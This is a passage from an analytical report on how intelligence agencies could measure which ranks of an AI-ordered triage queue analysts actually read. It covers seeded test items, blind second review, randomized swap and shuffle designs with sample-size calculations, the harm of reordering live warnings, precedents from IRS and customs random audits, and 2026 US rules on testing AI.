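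Seeding can also change the behaviour it measures. People are more likely to overlook things they rarely encounter, and one purpose of TIP is to keep screeners alert by making threats seem more common. Detection rates from a queue with seeded items may therefore overestimate detection in a queue without them. The immediate feedback is also risky, because a screener who learns that the system inserted nothing may assume the bag is safe.

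Another gap in TIP is that at this airport it stored only total counts of the real bags that screeners rejected, many for ordinary reasons such as large bottles of liquid. Buser and colleagues therefore could not calculate false alarms. An agency could avoid this by also seeding items it knows to be harmless.

Reports are harder to fake than X-ray images in one respect, because a screener judges a bag from the picture, while an analyst may look up the people named in a report, find no trace of them and realise that it is a test. The agency would need to create supporting records too, or stop the test at the first lookup and count the item as detected. Producing the items themselves seems feasible. At the Laboratory for Analytic Sciences' summer conference, one team wrote conversations in several languages and recorded them in a restaurant and a moving car to imitate poor audio. The agency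 would also have to withdraw each fake before it reached anyone who might act on it.

### Blind second review

Seeded items test whether analysts catch the kinds of warning the agency thought to write. To find misses it did not foresee, the agency can draw a random sample of real items after the analysts have finished, including items nobody opened, and give them to a second reviewer. The reviewer must not know an item's rank, its score or what the first analyst did with it, since any of these could influence the judgement.

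Suppose 10,000 items pass through ranks 31 to 40 in a month and analysts escalate 20, all correctly. Reviewers read a random 500 of the remaining 9,980 and find 2 that analysts should have escalated. That rate implies about 40 missed items among the 9,980, so the analysts caught about 20 out of 60. The estimate is very rough because it depends on only two findings. The 95% confidence interval is about 5 to 144 missed items, which means the analysts caught between 12% and 80% of the items that needed escalation.

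Reviewers miss important items too, but if two of them read the same sample independently, you can estimate how many from the overlap between their findings. Suppose one finds 10 important items, the other finds 8, and 6 are the same. The first reviewer found 6 of the second's 8, or 75%, so they probably found about 75% of all the important items in the sample. That puts the total at about 10 / 0.75, or 13, one more than the 12 the two reviewers found between them. This estimate will be too low if some items are so subtle that both reviewers tend to miss them.

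Microsoft has carried out a large blind review, though for a different purpose. For each of 1,000 customer organisations, security researchers read the whole queue of active incidents and chose the 20 that analysts should see first, without knowing the ranker's scores or order. On average, 92.8% of the ranker's top ten matched the experts' choices, compared with 52.1% when incidents were ordered by severity. For the ranker's top twenty, the match was 96.9%, so on average fewer than one of the experts' twenty incidents ranked below 20th. If that held in an intelligence queue, poor scrutiny of low-ranked items would matter much less than the examination curve suggests.

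Security researchers also supplied some of the ranker's weights, which raised the agreement considerably, so the ranker and the reviewers may share blind spots. The experts chose twenty incidents from every queue, whether quiet or full of emergencies, so the figures do not count missed attacks. Freitas and colleagues compared the experts' choices with the ranker's order, not with what customers' analysts opened. An agency would need to make that second comparison to measure scrutiny.

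The main demand is on reviewers' time. Stray recommends regular human evaluation of what such systems select, using scales that intelligence agencies already have for judging analytic quality, but leaves open whether ordinary analysts or a special team should do it. Reviewing only a sample keeps the work manageable, and the agency can sample more heavily from ranks where it suspects problems as long as it weights the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

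A review of ordinary lists cannot show that low rank caused the misses. The important items at rank 40 may be the hardest to recognise, and analysts might have missed them at rank 1 too. The agency can test this by reviewing items from a swap experiment and comparing the share of important items that analysts missed at the higher and lower ranks.

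## How many list views the measurement needs

An agency will have far fewer list views than Google or Expedia. A swap or shuffle gives a response rate at each rank, which is the share of list views in which the analyst opens the item there, escalates it or takes another action the agency has chosen to count. These rates vary by chance, so the agency should work out beforehand how many views it needs to detect a difference between two ranks.

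### The sample-size formula

Suppose that randomization has made the items at two ranks equally good on average, and that the response rates there are a and b. The experiment then needs about this many list views:

views = 7.84 × [(1 − a)/a + (1 − b)/b] / (ln(b/a))²

With that many list views, the experiment has 80% power at the 5% level. This means it has an 80% chance of yielding a statistically significant difference if the ranks really differ this much, and a 5% chance if they don't differ at all.

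The formula uses the logarithm of the ratio b/a because errors in logarithms are easy to combine. *Evaluation of exposure-specific risks from two independent samples*, a paper on disease rates, shows that the logarithm of a rate a, measured in n trials, has a variance of about (1 − a)/(n·a). Each list view is a trial at both ranks, so the variance of ln(b/a) is the term in square brackets divided by n. For 80% power at the 5% level, the true ln(b/a) must lie 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors from zero, and 2.8² is 7.84.

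When ranks 2 and 3 of the five-rank example swap half the time, the click rates are 0.245 and 0.175, and the formula gives 7.84 × 7.80 / 0.113, or about 540 views. Rates of 0.010 and 0.008 need about 35,000. The bracketed term is 29 times larger because responses are rare, and the smaller relative gap between the ranks more than doubles the requirement. *All about Sample-Size Calculations for A/B Testing* (Zhou, Lu and Shallah, 2023) sets out the standard formula for a difference between two proportions, which gives almost the same answers, 531 and 34,962.

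The formula ignores correlation within a list view, although the same analyst responds at both ranks. *Calculating unreported confidence intervals for paired data* uses a variance formula for such pairs that in effect subtracts 2 × (p/(ab) − 1) from the bracket, where p is the chance of a response at both ranks in one view. If analysts never open both items, the bracket grows by 2 and the number of views needed rises from 540 to about 680. If they open both twice as often as independence would imply, about 400 views are enough. With response rates near 0.01, the same corrections change the number of views needed by less than 1%.

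### Comparing designs at equal precision

Suppose an agency wants to estimate θ_5/θ_1 in the five-rank example with a standard error of 10% of its value. Shuffling all five items gives click rates of 0.30 at rank 1 and 0.09 at rank 5, so the bracket is 12.4. Dividing by 0.1² gives about 1,240 views.

RandPair multiplies four ratios. Their estimates are independent, so the variance of the logarithm of the product is the sum of the variances of the four log ratios. The brackets for the four pairs, from the top down, are 3.4, 7.8, 16.0 and 36.9, which sum to 64.1. Each pair gets only a quarter of the traffic, which quadruples the total to 256, about 21 times the figure for the shuffle.

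The table compares these designs to first-rank swaps that split their traffic equally among ranks 2 to 5 and count clicks on both swapped items.

| Design | Views needed | Expected clicks lost per view | Total clicks lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle of all five (RandTop-5) | 1,240 | 0.17 | 210 |
| First-rank swaps | 4,980 | 0.074 | 370 |
| Adjacent-pair swaps (RandPair) | 25,600 | 0.009 | 220 |

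The shuffle and the adjacent swaps lose nearly the same number of clicks in total, but the swaps spread the loss over many lists and the shuffle over only a few. The swaps also give much smaller errors at the upper ranks. Once each design reaches a 10% error at rank 5, the error at rank 2 is about 2% for the swaps and 7% for the shuffle.

This near-equality does not hold in general. If every item's relevance were 0.4 higher, the swaps would lose about 17% fewer clicks than the shuffle at equal precision. If the relevances were 0.9, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the swaps would lose nearly three times as many clicks as the shuffle, because the low-relevance items at the bottom get so few clicks that estimating the last two ratios takes a lot of traffic.

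Splitting the traffic equally also takes more views than necessary. The swaps need the fewest views when each pair's share is proportional to the square root of its bracket, which here gives 13% of the views to ranks 1 and 2 and 41% to ranks 4 and 5. They then need about 21,600 views and lose about 160 clicks, fewer than the shuffle loses. An agency would have to estimate the response rates in advance to set these shares, but a short pilot would probably be accurate enough.

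### What 20 analysts can measure in a month

A unit of 20 analysts who each have 10 list views a day produces 4,000 list views in a month of 20 working days. Suppose first that useful items are common, so analysts open items as often as people click in the five-rank example. Then suppose that the agency counts escalations, which are 30 times rarer but fall with rank in the same way. After a shuffle, analysts would escalate 1% of items at rank 1 and 0.3% at rank 5. If the experiment alters lists all month, the approximate 95% confidence intervals around the true ratio of 0.30 are:

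| Design | Counting openings | Counting escalations |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle of all five | 0.27 to 0.33 | 0.16 to 0.57 |
| First-rank swaps | 0.24 to 0.37 | 0.08 to 1.1 |
| Adjacent-pair swaps | 0.18 to 0.49 | 0.02 to 5.3 |

When openings are the outcome measured, any of these designs shows that analysts examine rank 5 much less often than rank 1. The shuffle measures the ratio between the two well and has enough views to tell every pair of neighbouring ranks apart. The adjacent swaps have 1,000 views for each pair, which is enough to separate rank 1 from 2 and rank 2 from 3. Separating rank 3 from 4 would take about 2,500 views, and rank 4 from 5 about 3,500.

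Escalations are much less informative. The shuffle would produce about 40 at rank 1 and 12 at rank 5. That is enough to show a decline, but not enough to tell whether analysts examine rank 5 half as often as rank 1 or a sixth as often. Telling apart two ranks with escalation rates of 1% and 0.8% would take almost nine months. In the last pair, the adjacent swaps would yield only about two escalations at rank 4 and one or two at rank 5. There is a fair chance that one of these counts would be zero, which would make the ratio zero or impossible to calculate.

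These figures are optimistic. An agency that altered only a tenth of its list views would need ten times as long. Analysts who check a queue ten times a day also see many of the same items again, and they do not usually reopen a report they dismissed an hour ago. If the contents changed only once a day, the month's 4,000 views might provide little more information than 400 views of fresh lists.

### Getting more from the same unit

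The easiest remedy is to count a frequent outcome. Here, counting openings instead of escalations gives the same precision with about one thirty-fifth of the views. But openings may decline less steeply with rank than escalations do, as in the previous section's example, so a precise curve for openings can still be wrong for missed warnings.

Another way to reduce the number of views is to measure bands of ranks, such as 1 to 10 and 11 to 20, instead of single ranks. The software swaps the two blocks of ten items in half of the list views, and the agency compares the average response rates in the two bands. Each view then supplies ten observations per band. If the average rates were 0.010 and 0.008, ten independent observations per view would reduce the required views from 35,000 to 3,500, which would take less than a month to collect. But the observations in a band are correlated, because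 an analyst who stops at rank 10 misses the whole lower band. With a correlation of 0.1 between items in a band, the ten observations would be worth about five independent ones, and the experiment would take about seven weeks.

Using bands shortens the measurement but doesn't reduce the total harm, because exchanging ten pairs of items does about ten times as much harm per view as exchanging one similar pair over the same distance. The band estimate also hides any change within the band, so an agency could not use it to learn that its analysts usually stop at rank 14.

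Fitting a smooth curve lets the estimate at each rank use data from neighbouring ranks without moving more items, much as interpolating between ranks 11 and 19 does at Thumbtack. If the agency assumes that examination falls by the same proportion from each rank to the next, all four ratios in the RandPair chain estimate one number, and θ_5/θ_1 needs half as many views. But the true proportions in the example are not quite equal, so the fitted curve would give about 0.27 at rank 5 instead of 0.30. Collecting more data would not remove this error.

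A weaker assumption is only that the curve never rises. Wherever the measured rate goes up from one rank to the next, the analyst replaces both rates with their average, weighted by the number of views. This removes obvious noise at the bottom of the list, where true differences are small, but does little near the top, where the measured rates already fall. It would also erase real rises, such as the one at the bottom of Thumbtack's first page.

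Five similar units could pool their data and collect 35,000 views in about seven working weeks. But units differ in their subjects, screens and workloads, and the pooled click rates would mostly reflect the units that respond most often. The agency can avoid that by estimating the log ratio in each unit and averaging the results, but this gives small, noisy units as much influence as large ones. It can also move each unit's estimate part of the way towards the average. Suppose one unit measures 0.2 and the other four average 0.4, so the average of all five is 0.36. If chance error is about as large as the real spread between units, the best guess for that unit is about halfway between 0.2 and 0.36, or 0.28.

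If the agency already runs two rankers side by side, it can add data harvested from them. AllPairs uses this data more efficiently than a chain of ratios between adjacent ranks does.

#### Randomizing within each analyst

The agency should vary the order within each analyst's own list views, because some analysts open far more items than others. Suppose instead that ten analysts always see the top item in first place and the other ten always see it in fifth. If the logarithms of the analysts' opening rates have a standard deviation of 0.5, these differences alone give the comparison between the two groups a standard error of about 22%, however many lists each analyst reads. When every analyst sees the top item in both places, the differences in overall opening rate cancel.

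A simulation in *Published estimates of group differences in multisensory integration are inflated* compared two groups of people on a perceptual illusion. Raising the number of trials per person from 10 to 1,000 did not increase statistical power, because responses varied more between people than between one person's trials.

Assigning each analyst to a single condition also makes the ordinary sample-size formula underestimate the sample needed. Zhou and colleagues give an example in which software randomizes users, who each have several sessions. Treating the sessions as independent gives a requirement of 1,440 per group, but allowing for similarity between a user's sessions raises it to 3,986. In a real test, the same correction increased the required duration from one week to four. In their simulations, the standard method also raised the rate of false alarms from 5% to 11%, and to 26%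 when users averaged 20 sessions.

The analysis can fix this by treating users, not page views, as the independent units. *Flexible Online Repeated Measures Experiment* (2015) does this by writing the click rate as clicks per user divided by page views per user. The uncertainty then depends on how much users differ in their total clicks and page views. This approximation works best with many users, but in one simulation by Zhou and colleagues with a large effect, the false-alarm rate was only 5.6% with 27 users per group.

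Randomizing within analysts also has a drawback. An analyst who has seen a few altered lists may start to read ordinary lists more suspiciously, and the unit has no unaffected analysts left for comparison.

### Why analysts' differences still limit precision

Within-analyst randomization cancels differences in how much people open, but not in how steeply their attention falls with rank. Eye-tracking studies suggest that this steepness does vary between people. *Eye-Tracking Reveals the Personal Styles for Search Result Evaluation* (2005) divided 28 people into "economic" evaluators, who decided quickly on little information, and "exhaustive" ones, who looked at more before acting. In *Individual Differences In Gaze Patterns For Web Search*, Dumais, Buscher and Cutrell also found groups of searchers with distinct gaze patterns.

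Baker, Vilidaite and colleagues (2020), in *Power Contours*, give the variance of measurements across people as the true variance between them plus the noise in each person's own result. For m analysts with k list views each, the variance of the average log ratio is therefore

(σ_b² + σ_w²/k) / m

where σ_b is the standard deviation of analysts' true log ratios and σ_w² is the noise variance from a single view. More views shrink only the second term.

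For shuffled lists and openings in the five-rank example, σ_w² is 12.4. If σ_b is 0.5, about two thirds of analysts have a true θ_5/θ_1 between 0.18 and 0.49. With 20 analysts and 200 views each in a month, the standard error is then 12.5%, compared with 5.6% if all analysts had the same true ratio. Running the experiment for a year would reduce it only to 11.3%. Forty analysts with 100 views each, the same total as the original month, would bring it below 10%.

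The two terms are equal after 50 views per analyst, or five working days. After that, the agency learns more by adding an analyst than by collecting more views from the same analysts. For escalations, σ_w² is about 431, and the terms become equal only after about 1,700 views per analyst, which takes more than eight months. Running the experiment longer is therefore more useful for a unit that counts rare outcomes than for one that counts openings, which would do better to recruit more analysts.

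Psychologists also have to choose between testing many people on few trials and few people on many. In *How Many Participants?*, Miller (2023) compared these designs by simulating experiments with samples from eight large sets of reaction times. Using more people gave more power for 14 of the 19 effects and less for only one. In one case, experiments with 20 people and 10 trials per condition detected the effect 58% of the time, compared with 12% for 10 people and 20 trials per condition. Part of that gap arose because the effect shrank with practice. Experienced analysts presumably have settled habits, so the gap would probably be smaller for them.

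The limit applies to conclusions about analysts in general. If the agency only wants the average for the 20 people now in the unit, their differences are part of what it is measuring, and more list views will keep improving the estimate. But staff change, and a curve that fits this year's analysts may not fit their replacements. In the same month of shuffled lists, an analyst who reads at the average rate will have about 60 openings at rank 1 and 18 at rank 5. That is enough to distinguish someone who examines rank 5 half as often as rank 1 from someone who examines it a tenth as often, but not enough to put all 20 analysts in a reliable order.

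## Running such an experiment in a live intelligence queue

US intelligence agencies are starting to let machines triage what their analysts read. The CIA plans to use AI "coworkers" for this, and the NSA is exploring the idea, according to ExecutiveBiz's *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (2026). *Artificial Intelligence*, a review by Congress's audit office, GAO, describes a system already in use, the Defense Department's Maven, which detects objects in imagery and video and directs analysts to abnormal or significant activity in near real time. An agency could use several methods to measure how far down such a queue its analysts read, but some would risk analysts missing real warnings.

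### What it costs to move an item

An item that moves down from rank i to rank j may reach the analyst later, or the analyst may never get to it. If the item is urgent with probability u, the expected cost is

u × [θ_j × d × c + (θ_i − θ_j) × M]

where d is the added delay, c is the cost of each hour's delay to an urgent item, and M is the cost of missing one. The first term covers analysts who read far enough to find the item at either rank. The second covers those who would have examined it at rank i but not at rank j.

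The item that moves up gains the same bracketed term multiplied by u', its own chance of being urgent. The net loss from a swap is therefore (u − u') times that term, which is zero if the two items are equally likely to be urgent.

In the five-rank example, suppose that the chance of urgency falls from 1% at rank 1 to 0.8%, 0.6%, 0.4% and 0.2% further down, and that each rank an item drops delays it by ten minutes. A thousand swaps would have these effects:

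| Ranks swapped | Urgent items moved down | Unread because of the swap | Read because of the swap | Net unread | Net added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 10 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 0.6 | 14 minutes |
| 2 and 3 | 8 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 10 minutes |
| 3 and 4 | 6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 8 minutes |
| 4 and 5 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 6 minutes |
| 1 and 5 | 10 | 7.0 | 1.4 | 5.6 | 96 minutes |

Nearly all the harm comes from unread items. If missing a warning is as bad as delaying it by 100 hours, a thousand swaps of the first two ranks do harm equivalent to 60 hours of delay through missed items, and add a quarter of an hour of actual delay. The balance would change if unread items stayed in the queue and the analyst usually found them an hour later, because most misses would then be one-hour delays, although an hour is too long for some warnings.

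### The designs, from least to most disruptive

The unit of 20 analysts from the previous section has 4,000 list views a month. If every view contained new items, about 120 of the items would be urgent, and analysts working in production order would leave about 37 of those unread. The table shows how many more urgent items each design would leave unread if it ran in every list view for a month, with swaps happening half the time.

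| Design | Extra urgent items unread | What it can measure | What it cannot measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvesting from rankers run side by side | None, if the rankers are equally good | Ratios between ranks where the rankers disagree | Ranks where they always agree |
| Random order among tied items | Close to none | Ratios between ranks that tied items share | Ranks that never hold a tied item, often including the first |
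| Adjacent swaps below a protected top two | 0.4 | The shape of the curve from rank 3 down | How rank 3 compares with rank 1 |
| First-rank swaps | 5.9 | Every rank relative to the first | θ_1 itself |
| Full shuffles | 14 | Every rank relative to the first | θ_1, and reading habits specific to a well-ordered list |
| Replay of archived queues | None, if colleagues cover the live queue | The whole curve, including the top | Behaviour under live pressure |

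#### Harvesting

Agencies may soon have many ranker changes to harvest. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (June 2026), on AI in national security, directs them to speed up adoption of the most advanced models from multiple vendors. An agency comparing two vendors' rankers could randomly assign each list view to one of them and estimate the examination curve from where their rankings differ, without deliberately reordering results.

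Harvesting from successive rankers is riskier because the choice of ranker must be independent of the material and its readers. The NSA, for example, was due to carry out a major reorganisation between October 2026 and January 2027. If it replaced a ranker during those months, the new one would serve new mission centres with different analysts and subjects, and those changes could look like an effect of rank in a before-and-after comparison.

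Even when two good rankers run side by side, they will often put the same item first. The agency would then learn little about rank 1, however much data it collected at lower ranks.

#### Random order among ties

Many queues use coarse scores. If twelve reports all have "medium" priority, the software still has to put them in some order. Choosing that order at random does little harm, because their scores don't favor one report over another. Within the tied group this is a full shuffle, so it estimates examination probability as precisely as a full shuffle does.

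Because the number of high-priority items varies, tied groups cover different ranks at different times, and the agency can combine estimates from groups that share a rank. Suppose ties cover ranks 2 to 4 on Monday and ranks 4 and 5 on Tuesday. Monday's data give θ_4/θ_2 = 0.57 and Tuesday's give θ_5/θ_4 = 0.75. Their product is 0.43, the correct value of θ_5/θ_2. This works only if analysts read the same way on both days, which is doubtful if one day was much busier. It also gives no estimate for rank 1 if the top item never ties.

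The ranker's scores must be tied before rounding, because a display that shows both 94.6 and 95.4 as 95 hides a difference between them. If the software currently breaks ties by showing the oldest item first, random order would make some old items wait longer. The agency could limit this by shuffling only items that arrived within the same hour.

#### Adjacent swaps below a protected band

A manager might allow swaps as long as the first few ranks never change. This protects the items most likely to matter, but it also prevents the experiment from measuring how attention falls across those ranks.

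Suppose the agency protects ranks 1 and 2 and swaps neighbours from rank 3 down. The swaps give θ_4/θ_3 = 0.8 and θ_5/θ_4 = 0.75, so analysts examine rank 5 at 0.6 times the rate of rank 3. That could mean they examine rank 5 in 60% of list views, if they always examine rank 3, or in 12%, if they examine rank 3 in only 20%. The swap data fit both cases equally well because items never move between rank 3 and the protected ranks.

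Records of what analysts open and what appears on their screens can narrow the range. Analysts open the item at rank 3 in 15% of production lists, so θ_3 is at least 0.15 and θ_5 at least 0.09. If rank 3 appears on the screen in 80% of list views, θ_3 is at most 0.8 and θ_5 at most 0.48. The true value of 0.3 lies between these bounds, but so do values that would require quite different staffing.

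More swaps below the band would not link rank 3 to rank 1. That link requires some items to appear at both ranks, so an item that would normally be first must sometimes appear lower. Harvesting can provide such moves without a deliberate swap if the rankers sometimes disagree about the top item. Another option is to place seeded items at random below the band.

#### First-rank swaps and full shuffles

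First-rank swaps measure the top of the curve directly, but in the example they leave about 15 times as many extra urgent items unread as adjacent swaps below the band. A full shuffle leaves even more unread in a month, but it could stop sooner because it needs only about 1,240 list views to estimate θ_5/θ_1 with a 10% standard error. By then it would have left about four extra urgent items unread, while first-rank swaps would take 4,980 views and leave about seven unread. These figures depend on analysts reading altered lists as they would ordinary ones.

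#### Replaying archived queues

In a replay, analysts work through an old queue that can no longer affect anyone, so the experimenter can shuffle it completely. The agency may already know which items proved important, so it can count missed warnings as well as openings. It could also use an eye tracker for a few sessions in a secure room to help estimate θ_1.

Reordering archived queues is harmless, but reading them takes analysts' time. If each replayed list takes the place of a live one, collecting 1,240 views would leave 1,240 live lists unread, with about 26 urgent items that analysts would otherwise have examined. That is about six times as many as running the same shuffle live would leave unread. Replay therefore avoids this loss only if other people cover the live queue or the sessions replace existing training.

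NSPM-11 calls for a roadmap that should include a test range for national security uses of AI, if Congress provides the money. Such a range might suit a replay experiment, but analysts there would know that nothing depended on their choices, and they might remember how the events turned out. They would also be interrupted less than on a real shift. Replay is therefore probably better for comparing two screen layouts than for estimating how much analysts miss on a busy night.

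### Arguments over altering live work

The case for experimenting starts with the urgent items that analysts already leave unread, 37 a month in the example. A real agency doesn't know how many it misses. Managers who keep the production order accept those misses without being able to compare them with the cost of more staff or a shorter queue. They also change the order whenever they install a new ranker, usually without measuring how this affects what analysts read.

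Adjacent swaps at all four pairs of ranks would leave a net 0.7 more urgent items unread over the month, an increase of about 2%. If the results let the agency prevent even one of the 37 misses in each later month, the experiment would make up for that harm within a month. ExecutiveBiz quotes CIA Director John Ratcliffe taking a similar attitude towards adopting AI, though not towards reordering warnings at random: "We're going to take smart risks, we're going to experiment."

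This case depends on the agency being willing to act on the results. If it cannot afford more analysts and will not shorten the queue or change the screen, the curve has little practical value, and even a small risk is hard to justify.

#### One delayed warning may outweigh the data

An experiment that leaves 0.7 extra items unread on average will probably do no serious harm, but a single missed warning could concern an attack that kills hundreds of people. In the table above, a thousand swaps of the first two ranks cause analysts to miss 3.0 urgent items and to find 2.4 others. The agency would be blamed for the missed items and get little credit for the others. After an attack, investigators would find a log entry showing that software had moved the report down at random, but they would find no matching record of an attack that the agency prevented because a swap had moved another report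 up.

The reply is that the items left unread in the production order can be just as serious, and there are far more of them. An inquiry into one of those misses might reasonably ask why the agency never checked how far its analysts read. This reply is convincing for breaking ties at random and for swaps deep in the queue, where the items are about equally likely to be urgent, but much less so for first-rank swaps, which move down an item that the agency has good reason to think important.

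Managers can reduce the risk by excluding any list that contains an item flagged as urgent. The software must apply this rule before choosing the order, or the comparison will no longer be random. The resulting curve would describe only lists without flagged items. It might overstate how far analysts read in other lists, where a flagged item may take up their time.

A colleague could also immediately read every item that a swap moves down from first place. If the unit devotes a quarter of its 4,000 monthly views to ranks 1 and 2 and swaps them half the time, the colleague would read 500 items a month, which would take about 17 hours at two minutes each. The experiment could then measure the top of the curve with much less chance of missing a warning, as long as knowing about the second reader does not make analysts less careful.

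#### Analysts may stop trusting the queue

An analyst has good reason to rely on a ranker only if its order is informative. Once analysts know that some lists contain random changes, they may re-sort every list or read further down to be safe. This would take extra time even on unaltered lists and would distort the measurement. Keeping the experiment secret would avoid the problem until somebody discovered it, but the discovery would probably damage trust more.

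The agency can tell analysts that the experiment exists, what share of lists it affects and how far an item can move, without marking the altered lists. An announcement that reports with equal scores now appear in random order is unlikely to alarm anyone, but analysts might be alarmed to hear that one list in ten is completely shuffled.

The agency can also check for distrust by recording how often analysts re-sort the queue and how far they scroll before the announcement, then looking for changes in unaltered lists once the experiment starts. Users of Microsoft's security queue rarely changed the ranker's order, so a large rise in re-sorting would be easy to see in a similar queue. The agency could then stop the experiment before the distrust became a habit.

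#### Managers may use the results to judge people

A log detailed enough to measure examination also shows who left which reports unopened. A manager could use it in a performance review or to find someone to blame after a failure. But an analyst who never reaches rank 40 may have spent the shift on an important report at rank 2. A month of data per person is also too little to order 20 analysts reliably.

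Analysts who fear that their manager will count unopened items could also damage the experiment by opening each one for a second and closing it. The opening rate would then rise at the lower ranks while scrutiny stayed the same, and the agency would conclude that its queue was safe.

The software can replace each analyst's name with a random code, which still allows comparisons within one analyst's lists. A separate office can hold the key and destroy it at the end. Managers should receive only pooled results, not the raw log, because in a unit of 20 someone who knows the shift pattern might recognise a coded analyst. These measures protect analysts better than a promise not to look at individuals, particularly after a serious failure, when the pressure to look would be greatest.

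### Governments that already randomize scrutiny

Tax authorities face the same problem as an agency that learns only from what its analysts open. If they audit only suspicious returns, they never find out what is wrong with the others. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) therefore began auditing some returns at random in 1964, at first usually every three years. *Closing the gap* (W. P. Carey School of Business, 2007) reports that the IRS retired the original programme after a 1988 study and created the National Research Program in 2000.

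GAO's *Tax Administration* reports that the new programme's first sample was about 47,000 individual returns for 2001. GAO judged the programme's design sound. It also found the programme necessary, because the IRS was relying on compliance data from the late 1980s. By the business school's count, 41,000 people had detailed face-to-face examinations. That is a heavy burden for people chosen at random, and the IRS soon moved to smaller annual samples. The IRS (2007) announced about 13,000 random audits of returns for 2006, with similar numbers in later years, and planned to combine the results over rolling three-year periods.

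The audits serve two purposes that an intelligence agency would recognise. They improve the tools that select returns for ordinary audits, much as shuffled lists can help retrain a ranker. They also feed estimates of the tax gap, the difference between what people owe and what they pay on time. A later GAO report breaks down misreported income by how much of it third parties also report to the IRS. According to the report, the available data cannot fully represent noncompliance in some parts of the tax system, so even a national programme of random audits gives an incomplete picture.

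The programme also shows how quickly people can lose faith in a random choice. Steuerle, in *Improving the IRS National Research Program*, describes the suspicion that followed when the IRS audited two former senior FBI officials whom President Trump had often attacked. Although the samples for those two tax years contained more than 10,900 returns, these two audits led the head of the IRS and members of Congress to ask the tax inspectorate to review the selection (TIGTA, *National Research Program Tax Return Selection Process*, 2022). The law firm Chamberlain Hrdlicka summarised the inspectorate's conclusion in its headline, *TIGTA Finds IRS Audit Selection Process Flawed but Not Politically Motivated* (2022).

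An agency should expect similar suspicion if a swap moves a politically sensitive report. It should save the randomization program, the random numbers drawn and the order the reports would have had without the swaps, so that an inspector can reproduce every move.

CBP, the US customs and border agency, has a compliance measurement programme that dates from 1995. It divides imports into groups by factors including security risk, workload and past compliance, then draws a random sample from each group. CBP uses the findings to make operational decisions and to give Congress accurate measures of its work. An intelligence agency could divide its queue into bands in the same way.

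Customs inspections also show the risk of exempting trusted groups from random checks. Companies that join a trusted-trader programme and meet its security standards get fewer inspections. According to the Canadian Society of Customs Brokers, members in the programme's two higher tiers also became exempt from random compliance examinations. This saves time for companies that are probably honest, but random examinations can no longer test that assumption. GAO's *Supply Chain Security* (2026) found that 480 participants had been involved in about 2,200 security incidents between fiscal years 2020 and 2024, some involving narcotics or other prohibited cargo, and that CBP had not collected complete data on them. The exemption did not necessarily cause those incidents, but they show that companies labelled low-risk still need to be checked.

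Random audits and customs examinations give extra attention to cases that might have had none, while a swap moves attention from one item to another. The difference is smaller than it looks, because an auditor who spends a week on a random return cannot spend it on a suspicious one. The IRS accepts that loss so it can better choose which returns to audit later. The nearest equivalent to these checks in an intelligence queue is a blind second review.

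A European airport studied by Buser and colleagues offers a precedent for altering live security work. For years, it inserted fake threats into its screeners' X-ray images. The screeners knew about the tests, and the managers evidently considered the interruptions worthwhile. But the software did not delay real threats, so the airport took a smaller risk than an agency that moves a genuine warning in its queue. The researchers also used the data to work out how to tell good screeners from poor ones, and analysts might fear that their own data would be used the same way.

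### Rules in force in late 2026

#### Research on people

Defense Department research on people has to follow Instruction 3216.02, which adds requirements to the Common Rule, a regulation that many federal departments share. Duke University Health System (2026) lists the Defense Intelligence Agency as a component of the department. Michigan State University's *MSU HRPP Manual Section 2-2-A* dates the instruction's second change to July 2025.

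A 2013 Naval Postgraduate School policy defines human subjects research by two conditions. The activity must be a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge, and the investigator must either obtain data about a living person by intervening or interacting with them, or obtain identifiable private information about them. Reordering an analyst's list and recording the response looks like an intervention, so whether the experiment qualifies probably depends on its purpose. An agency that measures one queue to decide how many people to hire is managing its own work, while a university partner that wants to publish a general finding about analysts is doing research.

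The Common Rule also excludes authorised operational activities that support intelligence and other national security missions, and each agency decides which activities qualify. An agency could therefore run swaps in its own queue without the usual ethics review if it classed them as operational.

An outside partner has less freedom. The University of Nevada, Reno's *Department of Defense (DoD) Regulations for Human Research*, which follows an older edition of the instruction, requires a department official to agree before work begins that a project is exempt or is not human research, and to review and approve any non-exempt research. The Department of the Air Force's *Protection of Human Subjects and Adherence to Ethical Standards* (2024) requires a scientific merit review even for exempt research and adds a section on AI. Some independent review would be sensible even where the rules do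 not require it, because analysts may find it hard to refuse an experiment their superiors want.

#### Testing and monitoring AI

The US Congress's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6602* (2025), part of the annual defence act that became law in December 2025, is the clearest legal reason to measure examination probability. It requires the head of each intelligence agency to track and evaluate the performance of the agency's AI, including its efficacy and safety. The section doesn't mention examination probability, but an agency can hardly judge a ranker's efficacy without knowing which ranks its analysts read.

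Another part of the same law, the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), deals with measures of technology adoption. Counting users would not show how likely analysts are to examine an item at each rank, because an analyst who reads only the first three items still counts as a daily user of the ranker.

NSPM-11 requires testing and evaluation of AI in national security systems. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's "operation and outcomes" and take corrective action. A missed warning is plausibly an outcome of a triage system, so the definition could support an experiment, but the memorandum does not explicitly require one. A policy for governing AI in these systems was due within 90 days, by early September, and standard test methods were due for internal review within 120 days, by early October. Neither appears to have been public by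 then, and some of the methods may remain classified.

The memorandum also replaced more specific rules. The White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) had a section on cataloguing and monitoring high-impact uses of AI. The Electronic Privacy Information Center objects in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* that NSPM-11 has no comparable list of high-impact uses or minimum practices. Agencies now have a general duty to test their AI and more freedom to decide what that duty requires.

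The experiment also needs staff to run it. GAO reports that the Defense Department had 378 uses of AI as of February 2026, and that its central AI office faces workforce and collaboration problems in overseeing their responsible use. A January 2026 strategy directs the department to measure how new AI affects its missions. An examination curve would be a reasonable metric, but an overstretched office may prefer accuracy scores that it can calculate without involving analysts.

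#### Monitoring the staff

None of these documents sets a specific limit on recording what an agency's own analysts open. NSPM-11 forbids unlawful surveillance and requires agencies to respect Americans' privacy, but it does not address the use of experimental data in performance reviews. Agencies already log activity on their classified networks to catch leaks and spying, so analysts cannot expect their reading to be private. An experiment adds a record that could make analysts' ordinary choices about what to skip look like failures.

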